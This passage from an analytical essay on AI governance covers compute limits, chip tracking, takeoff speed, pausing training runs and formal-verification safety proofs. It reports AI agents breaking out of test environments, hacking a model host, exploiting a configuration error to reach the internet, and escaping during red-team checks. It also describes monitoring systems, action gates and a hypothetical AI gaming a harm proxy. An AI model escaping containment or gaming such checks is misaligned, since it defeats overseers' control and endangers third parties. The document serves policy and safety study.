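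Byrnes guesses that training would take 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 1/500 of the European limit. That is twice the level at which MIRI's proposal requires approval, and inspectors would presumably refuse because a brain-like algorithm would not be on their list. But 16 H100s could finish the run in about two weeks, and clusters of that size would be unmonitored under the proposal. If an AGI needed only 10^11 FLOP/s, the figure from Byrnes's preferred inputs, twenty years of learning would take 6 × 10^19 FLOP, far below every limit in the table.

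### Finding the chips

A limit on training compute works only if someone can tell when a training run is under way. Scher and colleagues therefore propose giving governments 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s into declared facilities, where inspectors would check what the chips were doing. The owners would keep their chips, and large datacentres could stay where they are.

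The memory limit matters for Cannell's estimate because a machine with 100 TB of GPU memory would have 78 times the limit of 1,280 GB, the amount in sixteen H100s, even if its chips were slow. Exceeding the limit would take at least 54 RTX 4090s, so ordinary owners of gaming PCs would be far below it.

Larger clusters are easier for governments to find. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. At Colossus 2's average power per chip, 1,000 H100-equivalents draw about 0.85 MW, or roughly a thousandth of San Diego's average use. Inspectors looking for a cluster that small would depend heavily on sales records, compulsory reporting and whistleblowers. Someone could also rent 1,000 GPUs for about $900,000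 a month, at the 2023 price Byrnes quotes, but the cloud company would have a record of the customer.

Ten H100s are below MIRI's limit, and Byrnes calls them "all-but-impossible to track or govern". Scher and colleagues at MIRI acknowledge that their treaty would not be robust if a method that needed far less computing power succeeded. Barnett and Scher (2025) similarly say in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that countries can probably see one another's AI projects now because training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change.

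### Why the proposed limits are so low, and what they cost

Grok 4's training took about 500 times as much compute as MIRI's proposed treaty would allow. Scher and colleagues would prefer the treaty to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They therefore set the compute limit slightly below what DeepSeek-V3's training used, to leave a safety margin for improvements in algorithms. DeepSeek-V3 was close to the best models of August 2025.

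Better algorithms would soon eliminate that room. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP will match a present run of 10^26 in about four years. At MIRI's guess of 20-fold a year, it will take about 18 months. The chip limit would have to fall just as quickly, and at threefold a year it would drop from 16 H100s to less than one in under three years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor consumer computers.

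For this reason they would also ban research into better general-purpose AI. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, few enough for governments to check on through interviews and whistleblowers. Byrnes worries about research in which people experiment with toy models and publish the results, but he thinks governments are so unlikely to restrict it that discussing the idea is a waste of time. He points out that when the United States restricted the export of an algorithm, the algorithm spread anyway and courts struck down the restrictions as unconstitutional.

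Rules aimed at large language models may even help Byrnes's method. He says that researchers who want to replace language models already present their work as the safer alternative, and that campaigners against language models may take these researchers for allies. Scher and colleagues similarly worry that a treaty covering only machine learning would encourage developers to look for methods outside its definition.

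MIRI's limits would place little burden on hobbyists. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. People could keep using existing models. A university with three servers of eight H100s in one building would have to declare them, and might have to move them to a monitored site and use them remotely. The larger burden is that everyone would go without better general-purpose AI, possibly for decades.

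Controls that covered the one-GPU case would be far more burdensome. The essay *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* says that IBM's Watson, a 2011 machine about as fast as one RTX 4090, is probably dangerous. Because people can link small computers together, the essay recommends a safety margin of at least a thousandfold. Desktop computers would then have to be much weaker than a Raspberry Pi 4B, a cheap hobby computer with about one six-thousandth the speed of an RTX 4090. Most people would lose their laptops and phones as well as their gaming PCs. The essay's author would gladly accept a machine with 512 kilobytes of memory, enough for text email and simple spreadsheets, if that removed the danger. Few voters would agree, and the author notes that people also need computing power to deal with other threats, such as climate change.

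### Stopping a project

Some proposals would let governments stop training directly instead of depending on the owner to stop it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", which would block training runs above a threshold either by controlling who can get the chips or by regulating the hardware itself.

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. In July, its AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by suspending reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August, though smaller runs continued.

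The second pause began after OpenAI discovered on 20 September that a research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models and looked for other weaknesses, partly by having AI agents try to escape, and some did. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says training restarted on 1 October.

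OpenAI itself decided to pause both times and chose when to resume. The pauses show that the owner of very large clusters can halt without losing control of the company or the hardware. They are weaker evidence that an owner would halt for months, or while a rival was about to overtake it. OpenAI says meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI's caution with a competitor's haste.

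OpenAI also expanded its monitoring with software that inspects the model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

An owner with 1,000 GPUs, or with one, could do the same for a similar percentage and could switch off a machine even more easily. The difficulty is getting every owner to do it, since one exception might be enough for a catastrophe. Suppose each owner has an independent 99% chance of stopping when asked. There is then a 95% chance that five owners all stop, and a 37% chance that 100 owners do. With 10,000 owners, each would need to be 99.99% reliable to reach even that 37%. Real owners' decisions are not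 independent, since a new law or a frightening accident would influence many of them at once.

### Time to learn from weaker systems

Testing is most useful when people can practise on systems too weak to do much harm. Byrnes expects them to have hardly any time to do this with brain-like AGI. He thinks the method will go from looking irrelevant to producing superintelligence in two years at most, and he doesn't rule out a single training run producing an impressive system and a superintelligence in the same week.

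He also doubts that anybody will release an early version. Developers of language models have to earn money to pay for more chips, but a team that needs only ten H100s does not. Its engineers would get more from improving the system than from preparing it for customers. Without a release, the public could not discover the system's faults, and regulators would have no product to inspect.

Tests of the system itself could be misleading, because a brain-like AGI would keep learning. It might fail a test of some dangerous skill and then learn it a week later. Byrnes also doesn't expect early versions of the new AI to do much safety research. He thinks that by the time they were good enough to help, they would find it much easier to invent a superintelligence than to make one safe.

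A group that is far ahead could gain more time by keeping its algorithm secret and using up its lead on testing. Byrnes thinks this would realistically add months, not years. A datacentre-sized AGI would make such caution easier, because fewer groups could catch up and each training run would take longer.

One objection is that a system that learns from scratch will be visibly poor at first. Byrnes agrees that it would have to improve laboriously, as AlphaZero did. But if twenty years of learning take two weeks, the system gets through a year's worth every 17 hours. Its developers could pause the run at any time to see what it had learned, which would give a careful team a real opportunity to notice problems, though a careless team could let the run finish without checking.

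Greenblatt uses AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, to argue that progress would be slower. Between the 15th and 40th hours of one run, it went from about the level of the world's thousandth-best Go player to somewhat above the best. But he estimates that a program properly adapted to each level of compute would need 30 to 300 times as much compute to go from skilled to strongly superhuman. If the same ratio applied to AGI, a team that reached skilled human level with ten H100s would need 300 to 3,000 to reach strongly superhuman level in the same time, well over MIRI's chip limit. The team could stay under the limit by running the same chips for longer, but if the first run took two weeks, one with 30 times the compute would take 14 months.

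Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argues that evolution works by small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it appeared. Researchers who had found only some of the parts should therefore get a weaker or more expensive AGI, which people could study. Byrnes replies that an incomplete version would do nothing that language models can't already do, so nobody would take much notice. The evolutionary argument suggests that partial versions would work in some way, but an AI as capable as a rat could still attract little attention from people who already have GPT-6 Astra.

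### Whether large, responsible owners could protect everyone else

Informal control might need to cover only the first few systems. If the first AGI needs a cluster, as Greenblatt expects, governments could find it and its owners could prepare for later systems that need less compute. Reducing the requirement from 10,000 H100s to the 16 that MIRI's treaty would leave unmonitored is a 625-fold drop, which would take about six years at threefold a year or two years at 20-fold. Byrnes doubts there will be such a period, because he thinks a small group might build AGI first.

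Owners of large datacentres would also keep an advantage after a gaming PC could run an AGI. If each copy needed 10^14 FLOP/s, the Colossus 2 datacentre could run about 15 million copies while a gaming PC ran one, or it could train a much more capable system. On this view, the balance of power matters more than what a gaming PC can do, because responsible companies and governments would have far stronger AI than any criminal.

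In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes answers that powerful actors may not use their AIs to protect the world from careless ones. They might fail to cooperate or not try, or attack might be easier than defence. He compares this with gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. He says clever people and powerful institutions could have banned it but haven't. He also argues that an AI's ability to start a pandemic depends on how capable it is in absolute terms. One or a few AGIs as inventive as von Neumann could probably do it, however many better ones existed elsewhere.

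His answer is more convincing for pandemics than for hacking. OpenAI expects its models soon to do most of its security work, including defence against other models, so at least one large company is trying to use its advantage. A software company can fix a flaw and send the update to millions of computers overnight, but protection against a new pandemic virus requires factories, clinics and cooperation in every country, which more computing power does not directly provide.

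Control over training would also be of limited use if criminals could steal the finished system. Byrnes expects trained weights to leak eventually, whatever the training cost, so he thinks the dispute over training compute matters little for governance. The hardware needed to run the stolen copy matters much more. If an AGI fit within Byrnes's first limit of about 100 billion bits (roughly 12 GB), a thief with a connection of one gigabit a second could copy it in under two minutes. He later raised the limit to 100 GB, which would take 13 minutes to copy. Either copy might run on a gaming PC. Cannell's 100 TB would take nine days to copy, and the thief would then need about 1,000 GPUs to run it, which inspectors would have some chance of finding.

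Some companies, such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, publish their models' weights, so people can get those weights without stealing them. Scher and colleagues want to halt AI development before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by being run. Once such a model exists, they say, governments would have to control the use of trained models as well as training, which would take more invasive measures than Scher and colleagues propose.

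## Control by mathematical proof at each hardware scale

Testing can find faults in an AI, but it can't show that none are left. Testers spent months on ChatGPT, yet users got round its safety rules within a day of its release. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* to argue that anyone who builds an AI that could be dangerous should have to supply a quantitative guarantee that it is safe. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory.

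### The parts of a safety proof

Dalrymple and colleagues want a guarantee with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks a proof that the AI will meet the specification, provided the world model is correct. They also accept weaker guarantees, such as a proven upper limit on the probability that the AI breaks the specification.

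A heater shows how the parts work together. In the world model, a room cools by between zero and one degree a minute while the heater is off and warms by between zero and two degrees a minute while it is on. The specification requires the room to stay between 15 and 25 °C. Once a minute, the controller reads the temperature and turns the heater on if it is below 20 °C and off otherwise.

Suppose the room starts between 15 and 25. If it is below 20, then a minute later it is no colder and still below 22. If it is at 20 or above, then a minute later it is no warmer and at least 19. In both cases the room is still within the limits, so the same reasoning applies to every later minute. This short proof covers every starting temperature in that range for any length of time, which no number of tests could do. But if somebody opens a window in January, the room may cool while the heater is on, in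 which case the world model is wrong and the proof no longer applies.

### Why proofs are easier to check than to find

Each step of a formal proof must follow from earlier steps by a fixed rule, so a computer can check the proof by reading it once. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) cite a 300-line checker for the proof language MetaMath. They would let AIs write programs and proofs, but not the checker. Even a superintelligence can't produce a valid proof of a false statement, so people could use its proofs without trusting it.

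Finding a proof is much harder. Suppose a proof has 50 steps with ten options for each, which gives 10^50 candidates. Even if testing a candidate took only one operation, Colossus 2 would need about 10^21 years to try them all. It is 35 million times as fast as an RTX 4090, but in the same time it could search proofs only seven steps longer.

Tegmark and Omohundro point out that splitting a proof into parts greatly shortens the search. In the example, finding the right halfway point would leave two searches of 10^25 candidates each. Colossus 2 could finish both in about two hours, while an RTX 4090 would take 7,600 years. A datacentre is therefore an advantage to someone who already has a good idea of how the proof should go.

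They also argue, from a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. This is a good reason to want proofs. But a system with no known proof may still be safe, since the shortest proof may be too long for anybody to find.

### Proofs about networks, actions and chips

The most ambitious kind of proof would be about the AI's own network. Researchers have mostly proved narrow properties, such as that slightly changing the pixels of one particular picture can't change how a network labels it. Even these are hard to prove, because the neurons in a common type of network can each be on or off. Just 300 neurons have about 10^90 combinations of states, so a verifier has to rule out most of them without checking each one.

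Delegation Risk Framework's *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems* puts the largest networks with verified properties of this kind at about a million neurons, and only in special cases. This figure is a rough guide because it comes from a secondary summary. GPT-3 has about 4.7 million neurons of the comparable kind, and Kimi K3 has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3. Size may be less of an obstacle than the difference in what people need to prove. A proof about small changes to one picture doesn't cover other pictures, and it is very far from a proof that a language model will never help anyone make a weapon.

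Tegmark and Omohundro think the insides of language models are "far too messy" to verify easily. They would use a neural network to discover a method, extract the method as ordinary code, and prove properties of the code. They expect the code to run as efficiently as the network, because they think networks are better than other programs at learning but not at carrying out what they have learned.

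*Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an automated system that studied a network that had learned to add, then wrote a Python program that used the same method. The researchers proved in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those the network had never seen. The speaker calls this a toy example. Addition is also easier to verify than a task such as running a company well, which nobody can define exactly. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that an AI may have to be an AGI before it can turn all its own knowledge into code, which could be too late. They hope that a second AI, with full access to the first one's network, could do this sooner.

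Proving something about the actions an AI is allowed to take is easier than proving something about the AI itself. Suppose an AI of unknown design controls the heater, but a simple gate forces the heater off above 23 degrees and on below 16. Between those temperatures the AI can turn the heater on or off freely, because the room can't get outside the limits in one minute. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI works or how large it is. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for this kind of guarantee, even when nobody understands the AI.

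A gate is much harder to design when the AI's output is advice, because the effects of advice depend on what people do with it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including a wide range of possible human actions in the world model and requiring a safe outcome for all of them. This avoids having to predict what people will do, but a gate this strict might block most useful advice, since somebody could misuse almost any of it.

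Proofs could also cover the chips themselves. Tegmark and Omohundro propose GPUs that run a program only if it comes with a proof that it obeys the chip's rules. Some rules would not require a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues mention chips that work only in one place, stop working after a set time or can be switched off remotely. Apple and Intel build protected areas into their processors to guard secret keys, and a chip can erase its keys if it detects tampering. But attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. A chip with a proof that covers every physical attack is still a proposal, and Tegmark and Omohundro list the theory it would need among their unsolved problems.

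### If one GPU is enough

These proposals concern powerful AI in general, so any account of what they would achieve at a particular hardware scale is partly inference. If takeoff is as fast as Byrnes expects, people may have no chance to correct a mistake, so a proof would be more valuable than in a slow takeoff.

A smaller system's learning algorithm would be easier to analyse, and it could be quite short if intelligence has a simple core. Somebody might prove, for example, that the program never writes outside its own part of the computer's memory. But the system's behaviour will depend mostly on what it has learned, and even Byrnes's limit of 100 GB would hold 50 billion two-byte weights, over a quarter as many as GPT-3 has. The system would also keep learning, so a lasting proof would have to cover everything it could ever learn, not just its present weights.

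Another difficulty in Byrnes's scenario is that nobody will know which program the proofs should be about until the new algorithm appears, although language models will already be good at writing proofs by then. Researchers could prepare tools and specifications in advance, but once the algorithm appeared they would have at most a couple of years, and possibly only weeks, to apply them.

A small developer wouldn't necessarily need a datacentre to have a proof. A large company could find a proof and publish it, and because checking takes so little compute, anybody with a gaming PC could confirm that it applied to their copy of the same program. The harder problem is still the developer who doesn't bother with a proof, or who changes the program so that the proof no longer applies.

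Tegmark and Omohundro recognise that malicious people can run open models on any hardware they can get. They propose requiring all sufficiently powerful hardware to check for proofs. If one gaming card is powerful enough, the requirement would have to cover every new gaming PC, and the RTX 4090s that people already own would still run unproven programs.

They also suggest building proof-checking into the things an attacker needs, such as DNA synthesis machines, drones and the control systems of dangerous laboratories, which works better in this case. A synthesis machine that can't make certain viruses is a safeguard against any AGI, whoever runs it. The safeguard covers only the dangers that somebody thought to specify, and every machine of that kind would need the proof-checking. Still, there are presumably far fewer DNA synthesis machines than gaming PCs, and few of their owners would mind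 the restriction.

### If AGI needs a datacentre

Nobody can yet verify anything interesting about a network that fits on one GPU, and a network that fills a datacentre would be harder to verify. Proofs about chips look more practical at datacentre scale, because governments would have only a few owners and manufacturers to deal with. Dalrymple and colleagues describe, as an example, a datacentre management system that shares out computing power among customers, keeps within legal limits on compute and blocks unauthorised programs. A limit on the number of operations is far easier to specify than harmlessness. If such a system worked, a datacentre could refuse a training run above MIRI's proposed limit without waiting for an inspector to notice it.

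Replacing existing chips with locked ones would take a few years. If every new AI chip had such a lock and the world's AI computing power grew 2.25-fold a year, the rate in Dean's forecast for *AI 2027*, the older chips would make up 20% of it after two years and 9% after three. An unlocked site as large as Colossus 2 would need about a tenth of the AI chips running at the end of 2025, and gathering that many in secret would be hard. A cluster of 1,000 GPUs would need very few. The case for provable chips is therefore strongest if AGI needs one of the largest sites, and becomes much weaker well before the requirement falls to one GPU.

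The owner of a datacentre also has the most computing power for proof searches like the two-hour one above. It might not use its chips that way, since it would have to take them from training or paying customers. A law could force it to do so by requiring a proof before training or release, as Tegmark and Omohundro want.

### Models of the world and definitions of harm

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, he says, it would be very difficult to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions to prove anything strong about an AI in the real world. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, makes the same point about proving that a molecule is safe for people, saying it would take "a thousand years of progress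 in microbiology" because scientists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

In a reply under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific comments but drew a different conclusion. He expects that over the next decade people will face much more powerful adversaries and AI will become much better at mathematics. Better mathematics would help with finding proofs, but it would help less with Dickson's objection, which is mainly about missing knowledge of the physical world.

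Dalrymple and colleagues give several replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that an AI can only carry out elaborate dangerous plans if accurate models are possible, so people should be able to build such models too. This is true up to a point, but a safety proof has to cover every plan, while an attacker needs only one that works and can change it when something goes wrong. Another reply is that any approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a real advantage, though it doesn't make the assumptions more likely to be true.

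Their most useful reply is that the guarantee can include the chance that the world model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a system with a valid proof has a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n of staying safe for n steps. Suppose ε is one in a billion and an AGI acts once a second. The guaranteed probability is 97% after a year for one copy, but it drops below 3% within an hour for a million copies. The copies might still behave safely when the model is wrong, but the proof would no longer give much reason to expect it. An AGI that needs little hardware would therefore require a more accurate world model, because existing chips could run so many copies of it.

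The specification may be even harder to get right. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague and that people sometimes disagree about whether anyone has been harmed. A chatbot's advice may also be harmful because of facts the chatbot couldn't have known. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. Or they could measure something that usually accompanies harm, such as hospital admissions. A capable AI might then keep admissions low while people got sicker, for example by making hospitals harder to reach.

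Dalrymple and colleagues respond that nearly every approach to AI safety needs some formal statement of what the AI should do. This is only partly convincing, because a human supervisor can stop an action that looks wrong without having defined wrongness beforehand. Their recommendation to use specifications that are stricter than necessary, or limited to one task, is more convincing. Engineers already write such specifications for aircraft controllers and medical devices. But these specifications restrict what the AI can do, and an AI allowed to do only fully specified tasks may not be very general. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* likes the idea of verified tools but thinks generally capable AI would outcompete them.

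### Machine-written proofs and Safeguarded AI

Finding proofs has become much easier since Tegmark and Omohundro wrote. The best result they could cite was a 2022 program that proved 82.6% of a collection of theorems people had already proved. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least ten years. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, its model generated the mathematical arguments, and staff helped prepare the manuscripts and write the proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Quartz reports that the Lean files contain no "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step.

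In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI said the text its model generated to find the solutions would cost about $2,000 at an existing model's prices. It is not entirely clear whether that is the total or the cost per problem. A small research group with access to the model could afford either.

A much larger release followed on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, from an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and an average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error in a proof, and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version. Proof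 checkers catch mistakes like sign errors, so the corrections are a reason to check the rest by computer.

Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says OpenAI withheld the prompts and the computing time for each problem. It quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who would treat claims about single-attempt solutions as unverified until others can repeat them. But anyone can run the checker on a Lean proof, and the result doesn't depend on OpenAI's honesty. Likewise, people could check a safety proof from an AI without trusting the AI.

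These results are good evidence that AI can now find difficult proofs. They are weaker evidence that it can prove an AGI safe, because a mathematical problem usually comes with an exact statement of what to prove. Software is somewhere in between. It is quite easy to specify that nobody can log in to a computer without the right password, but the proof may have to cover an enormous program.

The British government's research agency ARIA is now concentrating on software of this kind. It started its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work behind a mathematical "gatekeeper", and so build agreement that powerful AI should only be used that way. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he cancelled a plan to fund a specialised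 team to train AI for this work because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary skills soon.

Nora Ammann has since taken over as director, with Dalrymple as an adviser. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the programme's new thesis, says timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient to AI, and has moved the £18 million set aside for the cancelled work into tools for writing and checking proofs. ARIA has also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as power grids. It says fast progress disproved its assumption that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available.

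This change fits a world in which many people can run powerful AI, since a verified program protects its users whether or not the attacker's AI has a proof. There is some evidence that such protection works. Ammann cites seL4, a small operating-system core with a full correctness proof, which withstood sustained attacks by expert testers in real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Writing that proof took a huge human effort, and the effort required has historically grown quickly with program size.

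ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists £22 million for eight projects that will test whether AI can reduce this effort enough for software in everyday use. Their targets range from programs that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Ammann expects that if AI writes most of the proofs, the main risk of error will shift to the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check. The programme is due to end in late 2027.
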